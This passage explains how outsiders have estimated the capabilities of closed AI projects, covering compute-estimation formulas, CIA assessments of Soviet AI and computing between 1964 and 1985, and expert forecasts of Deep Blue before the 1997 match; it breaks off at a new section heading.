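# How well outsiders have inferred the true capabilities of secretive AI projects

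## What outsiders can see of a closed AI project, and how an estimate is scored

An artificial intelligence (AI) project is closed when its developer withholds how the system works, what went into building it or what it can do. An outsider is anyone without authorised access to the project, such as a foreign intelligence analyst, a rival firm, a journalist or an independent researcher. Companies, government agencies and armed forces have run closed projects, and since the 1960s outsiders have tried to judge them from whatever evidence they could get.

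Some outsiders estimate a project's inputs, meaning its money, chips, staff, data and computation. Others estimate its capability, meaning what the resulting system can do, measured on tasks. An outsider can get the inputs right and still misjudge the capability. Nobody can check either kind of estimate until the project, or someone with access to its records, provides better information, called a disclosure. The gap between the estimate and the disclosure measures how accurate the estimate was.

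### Reasons for secrecy

Companies keep their work secret mainly to stop rivals from using it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Google's AI laboratory tightened internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers so that competitors would not profit from them. The new rules also made it harder for staff to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. Patents protect published AI research poorly. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) quotes the researcher Nur Ahmed, who contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where a patent can protect a published finding. The usual example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models. Google patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google to use it. Armed forces have an older motive for secrecy, because an adversary who knows what a weapon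 can do may copy it or prepare against it.

Commercial AI developers have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote many indicators and added new companies. But some firms did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, as 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations), but it gave no figure in 2025. According to *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes, training duration or parameter counts of several of their largest systems. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network,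 and their count is the usual measure of its size. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is the best-known example of a system with such details withheld. Even evaluators who test models with a developer's permission face limits on what they can pass on. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what such evaluators publish, citing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

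### What still shows

Publications are the oldest source, and their sudden absence can be as informative as their content. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge a nuclear programme. He had noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, and he concluded that a secret project was the reason. He was right, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes, although the physicists had first stopped publishing by their own choice. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) traces the history of this self-censorship.

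Silence of this kind suggests that a project exists but not how far it has progressed. It is also useful evidence only when publication drops in an active field, and in AI that can happen for many reasons unrelated to secrecy. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Many companies have never published. 许 describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis of 317 private AI companies valued at over a billion dollars, which found that more than half had never taken the leading role in a scientific paper and that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their results.

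Hiring is easier to follow, because staff describe their own jobs in public. Nolan reports that the data firm Zeki analysed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies using only public information, so the count is probably too low. In early 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left; in the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Over the past year, specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of its leavers and 15.6% of its joiners, while the laboratory gained ground in robotics. Figures like these can reveal a change of direction some time before a product does, but they are poor evidence of how good the product will be.

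Chips need buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the computing capacity of large sites. By September 2026 its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. It put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, calculates the power that training hardware draws by multiplying the number of chips by the power of each, then by 1.82 for the servers around them and by 1.08 (the 2025 value) for cooling and other overheads. By this formula, a site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 73,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 700 watts each. Outsiders still don't know whether those chips are training one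 model or several, or answering customers' questions, so the figure is an upper limit on the number of chips in any single training run at the site.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from what it cost to train. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, a French model, using its known training cost and a cloud provider's rental price for chips. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on comments that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

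Outsiders can observe a system's capability when its developer demonstrates it or sells it as a product. A demonstration sets a minimum, since the system did at least that much at least once, but the developer picks the task and the date. A product is better evidence because anyone can test it on tasks they choose. Neither helps with an internal model, which the developer has trained and uses but has not released. For internal models, outsiders depend largely on insiders' accounts, such as those from more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

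A leak can contain the fact an outsider wants, and the recipient may still be unable to use it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway says that a British report judging an atomic bomb feasible reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in October 1941. The Soviet leadership did not act on it at first. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, suspected disinformation. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb nearly a year later, after information about German work had arrived by another route.

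### From spending to capability

Most estimates of an unreleased or undocumented system follow a chain of links that differ in strength. Spending buys chips, the chips run computations for weeks or months, this computation reduces the model's error, and lower error tends to go with better performance on tasks.

| Link | What connects the two | Kind of link | What the outsider has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
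| Spending to chips | Purchase or rental prices | Accounting | The price paid, and how much went on other things |
| Chips to training compute | The speed of the hardware | Physical | Utilization, training time, and how many chips served the run |
| Training compute to predicted error | A scaling law | Statistical | That the model follows the same curve as earlier ones |
| Predicted error to capability | Past scores on tests | Statistical | That lower error carries over to the task in question |

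For the physical link the standard formula is

C = n × p × u × t

where C is training compute in FLOP, n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u is utilization (the share of peak speed that a training run achieves in practice) and t is the training time in seconds. Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI that took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, an assumed utilization of 0.3 and 86,400 seconds in a day, the result is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed, so someone who knows everything else and guesses utilization within that range will be wrong by a factor of 1.7 at most. Other gaps cost more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, did not report the numerical precision of their calculations, and Epoch AI reckons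 that this alone could change the answer fourfold.

The alternative is to count the arithmetic that the model itself requires:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4. In mixture-of-experts models, only part of the network runs for any given token, so N counts only the parameters in that part.

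The rule gives only a rough estimate. For the 2017 transformer, which had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, it gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters that work as a lookup table and need no multiplication.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has the details, because the hardware formula usually involves guessing utilization. With a closed model, however, N and D are usually secret, while chips and training time leave traces outside the company. Stanford HAI also notes that the leading laboratories have stopped reporting parameter counts, but that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. Where enough is known to use both formulas, each can be used to check the other, since they share only C.

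Beyond training compute the chain becomes statistical. A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts a model's error, which for a language model means its error in guessing the next token. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the predicted error, N and D are parameters and tokens as before, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller models. E is the error that remains however large the model becomes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. If a developer increases both in the best proportion, this removable part of the error falls as a power of training compute. With an exponent of 0.15, for example, doubling the compute takes away about 10% of it. An outsider who overestimates compute by a factor of two will therefore predict an error only a little too low. Reasoning in the opposite direction magnifies mistakes,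 because a 10% misjudgement of the removable error turns into a twofold misjudgement of compute.

The constants apply only to one way of building models. Epoch AI notes that compute predicts test scores well within a single family of models and less well across families, though compute and scores are still correlated there. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several tests because its training data was carefully selected.

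When neither formula is usable, Epoch AI infers a closed model's training compute from its test scores. It collects scores for models with known training compute, fits an S-shaped curve to each test, finds the compute that would match the closed model's score on each curve, and takes the median across tests. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. The method also overestimates the compute of newer models, though to a lesser degree, because better training techniques raise their scores.

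Epoch AI grades its confidence in the figures in its database. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. For a Speculative estimate, the largest plausible value is almost a thousand times the smallest.

### Scoring an estimate

The simplest score is the error factor, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A factor of 1 is exact, and a factor of 2 means the estimate was half or double the true value. Epoch AI's test overestimated the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true 1.0 × 10²⁴, an error factor of 4.6. It underestimated Meta's Llama 3 405B at 2.6 × 10²⁵ against 3.8 × 10²⁵, a factor of 1.5. The error factor doesn't show the direction of the error, so that has to be reported separately.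 Direction matters because a government that overrates a rival will make different mistakes from one that underrates it. Judgements without numbers, such as a prediction that a machine will lose a match, have no error factor and can only be scored as right, too high or too low.

An estimate published before the disclosure is a better test of a method than a reconstruction made afterwards, because even an honest analyst then chooses the assumptions already knowing the answer. Epoch AI's exercise falls in between, since Epoch AI held back each answer but already had all of them when it designed the procedure.

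The last consideration is whether an estimate's sources were independent. Five newspapers that repeat one insider amount to one source. Dependence can be harder to spot in calculations. Inflection AI said that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, so any error in an outsider's estimate for GPT-4 carries over to an estimate for Inflection-2.5 based on it. Epoch AI warns against using compute estimates derived from test scores to study how compute affects test scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

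The reliability of a score depends on the disclosure behind it. Audited filings and declassified records deserve the most trust, because a company that misstates its accounts risks legal penalties and officials generally wrote the records for their own use. However, filings give sums of money more often than FLOP, and governments decide what to declassify. Technical papers rank next. Readers can use the two formulas to test the specific numbers in a paper against each other, but developers choose what to include and no auditor checks it. If the developer also publishes the model's parameters, which makes the model open-weight, anyone can count them. Test scores in developers' papers call for more caution, because Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

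Executives' remarks rank lower because they are vague and often aimed at investors or rivals. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on comments about the model's cost, ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about ninefold. Leaks rank last because nobody is accountable for the figure and it may be unclear what it covers. For some projects a leak is the best evidence available, and a score based on it is as doubtful as the leak itself.

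However well sources are graded, an estimate can be scored only if someone later disclosed the project, and disclosed projects are unlikely to be typical. Failed projects and the most closely guarded ones may never be disclosed. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, had the same problem when he worked for years from what little was open: "you have to go to where the lamppost is". Epoch AI's average error of 2.2 has this limitation too. It comes from a test on open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta with known training compute, but the method is meant to estimate closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If those companies train their models differently, the error for them could be larger, and nobody outside can tell by how much.

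Correct estimates are also more likely to be remembered than wrong ones. Historians of the bomb mention Flyorov because the gap he noticed did conceal a project, and they have no reason to mention anyone who wrongly drew the same conclusion from another gap. A fair record of a method has to include its failures, which survive mainly where an outsider wrote down a dated estimate before the answer was known.

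## Soviet AI research as the CIA judged it, 1964 to 1985

In July 1964, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged in *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* that Soviet work on AI was about as advanced as American work, in both theory and hardware. Its analysts expected Soviet research to progress at least as fast as research in the West, and thought significant theoretical achievements within five years were highly probable. By March 1985, the agency's view of Soviet computing had changed, and its analysts put the United States ahead in every field of general-purpose computing, by three years in some and more than ten in others. The agency released the 1964 report in 2018.

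The first estimate covered AI research but left out the ordinary use of digital computers, partly because the analysts expected thinking machines to need other hardware, perhaps modelled on the brain. The second covered computers and not AI. It is relevant to the first because the analysts assumed in 1964 that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once Soviet theorists had turned their ideas into designs.

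### The case for parity

Soviet scientists pursued AI as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and society. The CIA's analysts relied mainly on what these scientists had published by 1 May 1964, and some of it was good evidence. Mark Ayzerman, at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, had taught a machine to recognise handwritten digits. His method treated each image as a point in a space with one dimension for every measured feature, assuming that images of the same digit would lie close together. The machine constructed a "potential" around each training example, highest at the example and lower with distance. It then gave a new image the label whose potential was highest at that image's point. After training on ten samples of each of five digits, it correctly identified all 150 test samples of each digit. With all ten digits,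 it got 85% right. The CIA noted that a device then entering service in the United States used a very similar method to identify sonar contacts.

Other machines were harder to judge. A reader built in Kiev reportedly failed on only 2 of 35,000 typed numerals, but the developers of another reader published no reliability figures. The Soviet press had printed a picture of a device that enabled blind people to read ordinary print, but its developers had not published how it worked. The analysts also had no agreed standard for judging Soviet work. They observed that an American expert who found no Soviet work on a favourite approach would rate the Soviets lower, while that expert's opponents would credit them with having abandoned an unproductive approach.

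The analysts often relied on signs of official favour rather than on results. They attributed the apparently faster Soviet progress to the scale of government and Party support. They described a June 1962 conference in Moscow on the philosophy of cybernetics, which drew about 1,000 specialists. Six of its ten reports bore closely on AI, and participants argued over whether a machine could surpass its makers or be conscious. The CIA took such unusually free discussion, both at the conference and in print, as evidence that the regime considered the field important. From that importance the analysts inferred support, and from support they inferred progress. Each inference is plausible, but none is based on what any machine could do.

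The crowds and the free debate may also have arisen because Soviet cybernetics attracted people who wanted its label as well as people trying to build intelligent machines. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) recounts that the Soviet press denounced cybernetics as an American pseudoscience until Stalin's death made a change of line possible. In 1955 three mathematicians, all with ties to military research, published a defence of it in a leading philosophy journal. Other disciplines then used the name for protection. Genetics became "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economics became "economic cybernetics", as the historian Slava Gerovitch describes in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). By 1967 the recognised branches of Soviet cybernetics included chemistry, transport and justice.

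The analysts made one sounder comparison, between papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev on self-learning systems and papers from a 1959 American conference on self-organizing systems. They found that the two sets covered similar topics at a similar level, and put the Soviets two to three years behind in this area as of 1961. They warned that much of the Soviet research was apparently unpublished, and still judged the two countries to be at parity overall.

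Soviet writers were less flattering about the country's computers. *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (Gilbert, 1980), a study by a US Army captain, traces complaints in the Soviet press. In 1964 the newspaper Izvestiya published criticism of the computer industry's lack of central direction. Two years later Viktor Glushkov, the country's best-known cyberneticist, complained that the equipment attached to computers broke down almost every day and that work on software was disorganised. A 1968 article reported that most computers ran at less than half their capacity, and that some plant managers had wanted one mainly as a status symbol. Most of these complaints appeared too late for the analysts of 1964, but they show that the press could be a better guide than the scientific journals to whether the country could build and use computers.

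### Washington's alarm and the missing network

American officials had begun to worry before 1964. John J. Ford, a Russia specialist at the CIA, wrote several alarming reports on Soviet cybernetics that caught the attention of Attorney General Robert Kennedy. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., special assistant to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that Moscow was investing so heavily in cybernetics that it would gain "a tremendous advantage" over the United States. He thought self-teaching computers might be running whole complexes of Soviet industries by 1970. According to Gerovitch in Nautilus, a Soviet proposal for a single national computer network alarmed the CIA. The network would link every enterprise, process economic information in real time and optimise the entire economy.

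According to Peters, Ford was meeting the president's senior advisers one evening to discuss the threat from Soviet cybernetics when news arrived of photographs showing Soviet missiles in Cuba. After the crisis, the administration reviewed the issue and decided it was not an urgent threat.

Some of the CIA's analysts remained impressed. *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), a later secret CIA survey, reported that progress was accelerating in theory, engineering and applications. Much of its evidence was again institutional. Six new institutes had roughly doubled the number devoted to cybernetics, at least four new journals had appeared, and the state's Cybernetics Council had helped to organise at least six major conferences. The analysts also counted computer centres that might one day become nodes of the national network, and their total rose from 240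 to 350 during 1965. According to a footnote, the additional 110 were "built or identified" that year, so some of them may have been older centres that the CIA had only just found.

The analysts were more careful about the network itself than Schlesinger had been. They called it perhaps the highest priority of the long-range programme but judged that the work was at an early stage. Americans who attended a Soviet conference on automatic control in September 1965 thought that most computer control in the Soviet Union was still being planned or only displayed data to human operators.

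The CIA also revised its view of Soviet engineering. Two years earlier, its forecast of continued parity had depended on Soviet engineers being able to turn designs into equipment. The analysts now concluded that the weaknesses of Soviet computing came from the factories, not from a lack of scientific knowledge. They praised the BESM-6, a new computer capable of up to a million operations per second, but noted that its input and output units only matched equipment that had been available in the United States for six years. They still expected industry to improve "gradually but certainly".

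The Soviet government never built the unified network. Gerovitch explains in Nautilus that the industrial ministries did not want to share information or power. In the 1970s each built its own management system, incompatible with the others. The number of documents circulating in the economy rose from roughly 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron. More computers had made the economy harder to manage, the reverse of what Schlesinger had feared.

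The Americans had also wrongly believed that a unified programme lay behind the plan. Peters finds that its leaders disagreed deeply and could not settle on a definition of cybernetics. Andrei Kolmogorov based it on information, Aleksei Lyapunov on set theory and Andrei Markov on networks of probable causes.

### Delivery dates instead of journals

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) uses a simpler method. For each kind of equipment, it measures the Soviet lag as the number of years between the first delivery of a civilian product by an American manufacturer and the first delivery of its functional equivalent by a Soviet one.

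| Technology | US lead | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years | Chips of the same capacity |
| Microprocessors (processors on one or a few chips) | 4–6 years | Soviet chips and the US designs they resembled |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years | The SM series and Hewlett-Packard and DEC machines |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years | The Ryad series and IBM's System/360 and 370 |
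| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years | A 200-megabyte drive and its IBM counterpart |

The analysts estimated a further lag of five to ten years in large software systems. They thought the Soviets would not have a supercomputer before 1985, whereas the first American commercial one had reached its customer in 1976.

Deliveries of Soviet computers were harder to exaggerate than reputations, because plans, prototypes and speeches to Party congresses did not count and a delivered machine had a customer who knew whether it worked. The designers of the Elbrus-1, the most ambitious Soviet computer of the period, offered versions with up to ten processors in their brochure. In 1982 a source told the Americans that every Elbrus-1 he knew of had one processor, except for a single machine with two. Published speeds also needed correction. Soviet writers often credited the SM-4 minicomputer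 with 800,000 operations per second, but the CIA preferred a figure of 215,000 from other Soviet literature.

Soviet engineers had also made the comparison easier by copying particular IBM computers, so outsiders did not have to work out which American products the machines matched. Outsiders could also test the match. Gilbert reports that in 1975 the American firm Control Data bought an East German-built model from the Ryad series and ran programs written for an IBM 360 on it without modification.

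The method is biased toward countries that can build a few machines but struggle to build many, because one early delivery counts as much as mass production. The CIA estimated that accounting for volume and quality would add several years to the American lead, and about four for mainframes. Manufacturers outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller.

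The 1964 assumption about Soviet engineers overlooked manufacturing problems like those at a factory in Yerevan. The Soviets bought the factory complete from a Japanese company, with full documentation, to make a type of computer memory that stored data on magnetically coated wire. It was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under a twentieth of its rated output for that period. The Japanese equipment was sound. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals.

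A lag calculated from dates is only as accurate as the dates, and sources disagree even about well-known machines. Gilbert says the BESM-6 was introduced in 1957, and Peters says it entered production in 1958. The CIA reported in 1966 that the Soviets had first revealed it in May 1965. The CIA is more likely to be right because it was writing at the time. If so, an analyst who used one of the earlier dates would underestimate the Soviet lag by seven or eight years.

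The analysts of 1985 were less rigorous in their forecasts. They gave about even odds that the Soviets would make a major breakthrough in a field such as optical computing or optical storage, because the Soviets appeared to be investing heavily there. Analysts in 1964 had also treated spending as a sign of results to come.

Later histories support the direction of the 1985 finding, but they do not show whether its individual figures were right. According to Peters, the first BESM, completed in 1954, matched Western computers for no more than two years. After the BESM-6, significant Soviet advances came slowly while American ones continued. The 1964 forecast that Soviet research would keep pace was therefore an overestimate, at least for research that needed good computers.

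### From civilian machines to military ones

The 1985 comparison used civilian products, although its readers wanted to know about weapons. The CIA believed that civilian systems were a fair indication of Soviet capability in military general-purpose computing. Gilbert had made the same inference five years earlier, because the Soviets wrote so little about anything military. But he warned that Soviet military technology was generally more advanced than civilian technology, though still behind the best foreign work.

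The early history of Soviet computing supports the warning. In 1954 the government chose the Strela computer over the first BESM. Its manufacturers built seven, and all of them went to military work such as hydrogen bomb design, so a count of civilian deliveries would have missed them.

Other evidence favours the assumption. The Soviet armed forces could take the best components, but these came from the same electronics industry that supplied civilian users. A military version of the Nairi-4 minicomputer was a civilian machine modified with gold contacts. The planned civilian and military versions of the Elbrus would reportedly differ only in their testing.

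Even where the lag in components was real, it did not necessarily make Soviet weapons worse. Soviet designers compensated for inferior parts by putting three computers on each intercontinental missile, so that the others could take over if one failed. The American Minuteman missile had a single, more reliable computer. Individual Soviet computers did fail in test flights, but the CIA knew of no failed test that it could attribute to the onboard computers as a group.

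The analysts acknowledged that they had no information that any Soviet microprocessor was in use in, or designed into, a specific military system, though they expected to find such evidence. They could not tell whether Soviet weapons demanded little of computers because designers were habitually conservative or because designers knew their computers' limits, and they supposed that both were true. They were more confident about systems that needed very fast computers, such as missile defence, where they thought the lag had cancelled, delayed or weakened some projects. Because military users had priority for scarce machines, the civilian lag is best taken as an upper limit on the military lag.

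### Where parity was real

The 1964 judgement was reasonable for parts of the theory. An American review of Soviet research on switching theory, the mathematics behind the design of logic circuits, found that the Soviets were behind the US overall but pre-eminent in several problems, including estimates of how complex a circuit must be. The CIA cited the review in 1966. It also reported the impression of Americans at the 1965 control conference that Soviet work on controlling systems under uncertainty was somewhat closer to practical design than American work. Ayzerman's method of potentials had meanwhile developed into what the analysts called probably the major Soviet mathematical contribution to machine learning. Another researcher had shown that it was closely related to an established statistical technique for learning from noisy observations.

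Early Soviet engineers had also earned some confidence. Sergei Lebedev built his first stored-program computer in Kiev in 1950, independently of Western research, and an improved version of his later BESM became the fastest computer in Europe.

The Soviet record was weaker in heuristic programming, which gives a computer rules of thumb for solving problems. The CIA called the Soviets latecomers whose approaches were similar to and based on American work. Their research on chess was more original. The psychologist O. K. Tikhomirov filmed the eye movements of chess players and recorded how blind players touched the pieces, to learn how people narrow down the moves they consider. The results suggested two interacting levels of selection that no existing chess program reproduced. This finding was about human players, so it did not indicate how well a Soviet program could play.

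Published papers are good evidence for judgements of this sort, because analysts can read the theorem or the experiment directly. The analysts of 1964 went wrong when they also used the papers to judge the pace of the whole national effort, which depended on metals, factories and ministries that the papers did not cover.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, shows that outsiders can make such an error even when there is little secrecy. The Japanese government sponsored the project to develop parallel computers that could reason with logic, and its researchers published their aims and results. Foreigners still overestimated it, and fear of falling behind helped win support for government programmes in the United States and Britain. The project ended without the commercial success its admirers had expected. Outsiders had again treated ambition and state backing as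 signs of what a programme would achieve. Secrecy explains much of what the CIA did not know about Soviet weapons, but less of the 1964 verdict, which the analysts reached mainly from open literature.

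## Deep Blue, judged from its games, 1996 to 1997

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with custom chess chips, played two six-game matches against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the first 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996 and lost the second 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. Chess experts could watch every move the machine played, whereas the CIA's analysts seldom saw the Soviet machines they were assessing in operation. Most experts still rated Deep Blue too low before the rematch, and during it Kasparov came to suspect that a human was helping the machine.

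### Six old games and a rebuilt machine

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the opening game of their 1996 match, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied its play, found weaknesses, and won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. In the last game he slowly improved his position while the machine played without a clear plan, until its pieces were stuck in a corner. In another of his wins, a configuration error had cut Deep Blue off from its opening book, the store of prepared first moves. The error probably mattered little, because a database of 700,000 grandmaster games supplied most of the same moves.

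IBM's team then rebuilt the machine in private. Experts had to judge the new version largely from games by the old one, as others would later do with the Go program AlphaGo. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, toured playing exhibition games, but the full machine did not play in public. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) lists what outsiders knew about the changes. IBM had remade the chess chip, presumably to make it faster and give it more chess knowledge, and since August 1996 it had employed the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time to test and teach the machine. IBM also said that the new version had 512 chips and examined about 200 million positions per second, twice as many as before. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane had already published the general design, including its custom circuits, parallel search and new search algorithms, in *Deep Blue System Overview*.

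The published hardware figures were close. IBM's engineers later described 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, or 480 chips, so the published count was off by a factor of only 1.07. In 2002 the designers gave an average of 126 million positions per second for the longer searches of the match, so the advertised speed was too high by a factor of 1.6. Both advertised figures came from IBM, so their accuracy doesn't measure the outsiders' skill, but it does show that outsiders were not missing a large hidden increase in computing power.

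Most experts still expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He had just won the elite tournament at Linares with 8½ points out of 11, and his rating had reached a record 2820. He scored 2½. However, one short match is a weak test of the forecast. If his chances in each game had still matched his 1996 results of three wins, two draws and one loss, and the games were independent, he would have scored 2½ or less in about 9% of such matches. He also made a well-known opening blunder in the sixth game, probably by playing two moves in the wrong order, and lost in 19 moves.

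The quality of the play is better evidence that the experts had underrated the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer-chess specialists who followed the games in New York, found that it made fewer and less serious errors than in 1996, though they still thought Kasparov had played the better chess and had failed to use his chances. They saw the biggest improvement in the evaluation function, which scores a position on factors such as material, king safety and control of open lines. Several grandmasters had helped to test it, and Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a backgammon program that learned to play as well as the best humans, had helped to tune it. Outsiders could quantify the machine's speed but not this improvement. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Kasparov refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs, and he prepared the usual strategy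 against computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for positional mistakes. C. J. Tan, who led the IBM team, says in IBM's *Deep Blue* that Kasparov had prepared for a computer, while the team had programmed the machine to play like a grandmaster.

### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, on 3 May. By move 44 he had two pawns near the far edge of the board, where a pawn turns into a queen, and Deep Blue's position was lost. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio report by Foo (2014), Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, says it had been considering a move that would have prolonged the game as far as possible. At the last second it instead moved its rook to the opposite end of the board, where the rook did nothing to stop the pawns. The game ended after Kasparov pushed one of them to within a step of becoming a queen.

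A bad move of this kind can look like the result of deep calculation. If a machine rejects the move that seems to hold out longest, an observer might conclude that it has found a forced defeat further ahead than any human could calculate. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of the move. The statistician Nate Silver argued in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, which Boyd quotes, that Kasparov had taken it as "a sign of superior intelligence".

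The real cause was a software fault. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the chip design, described it in his book *Behind Deep Blue* a decade before Silver's. The bug was connected with how the program managed its time, and it produced a random move. It had already made Deep Blue Junior throw away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it on the night after game 1. All of this comes from the IBM team, but the fault is well attested because two members tell the same story, Hsu's version includes an earlier occurrence, and neither man had an obvious reason to invent a fault in his own machine. Press accounts have sometimes attributed the wrong move to the bug. In a 2012 Wired article, Finley was unsure which game the move came from and conflated it with the celebrated bishop move of game 2, which had nothing to do with the bug.

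The move's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Campbell presents the idea that it affected him as his own theory. Mig Greengard, Kasparov's long-time aide, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no influence on his later play. Kasparov was proud and was speaking 17 years later, so his denial does not settle the matter, but the evidence against it is hearsay about one evening.

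Robert Hyatt, who had written the chess program Crafty, certainly did draw the inference. In an online discussion titled *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, he at first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. He suggested that the rook move might have been the best Deep Blue could find, which would have meant an extraordinarily deep search. After another participant quoted Hsu's book, Hyatt conceded that the bug was real. He had proofread the manuscript years earlier but forgotten the passage.

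### The quiet moves of game 2

Kasparov's suspicion began in Game 2, played the next day. Deep Blue had the white pieces and restricted him from the opening onwards, until most of his pieces were confined to his two back rows. At move 36 it also had a pawn in the centre that no black pawn could stop. Grandmasters in the audience expected it to move its queen deep into Black's position, to b6 (36.Qb6), where the queen would attack a bishop and help to win two pawns. Computers had a reputation for taking material whenever they could.

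But while White's queen collected pawns, Black could advance a pawn to e4 and open lines for his shut-in queen and bishop. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5 axb5) and then placed its bishop on e4 (37.Be4), where it blocked the pawn. Black remained cramped, and White could attack later. A chess column in The Independent described this patience as very human.

Kasparov resigned after White's 45th move. Within a day, players on the internet had found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, letting Deep Blue take his bishop and then checking the white king endlessly with his queen. The draw was possible only because Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square on move 44. When his team told him at lunch, Kasparov thought for five minutes and agreed that he had missed it.

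He was not the only one, as another column in The Independent had looked at a different defence and declared Black "totally helpless". Campbell and Greengard agree that Kasparov also had a reason not to look for a way out, because he assumed that a machine able to play so well would not have left one. Greengard says that Kasparov would have tried his luck against a human, but that "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

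After drawing the third game, Kasparov publicly suggested that humans might have made some of Deep Blue's moves. He said that he knew how computers played, and that only the best players in the world could have found the bishop move. Yet the same machine had overlooked what he now called an easy draw. As Greengard puts it, "How could something play like God, then play like an idiot". The inconsistency would make sense if a human had chosen the bishop move and the machine had missed the draw on its own.

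### How the machine found the bishop move

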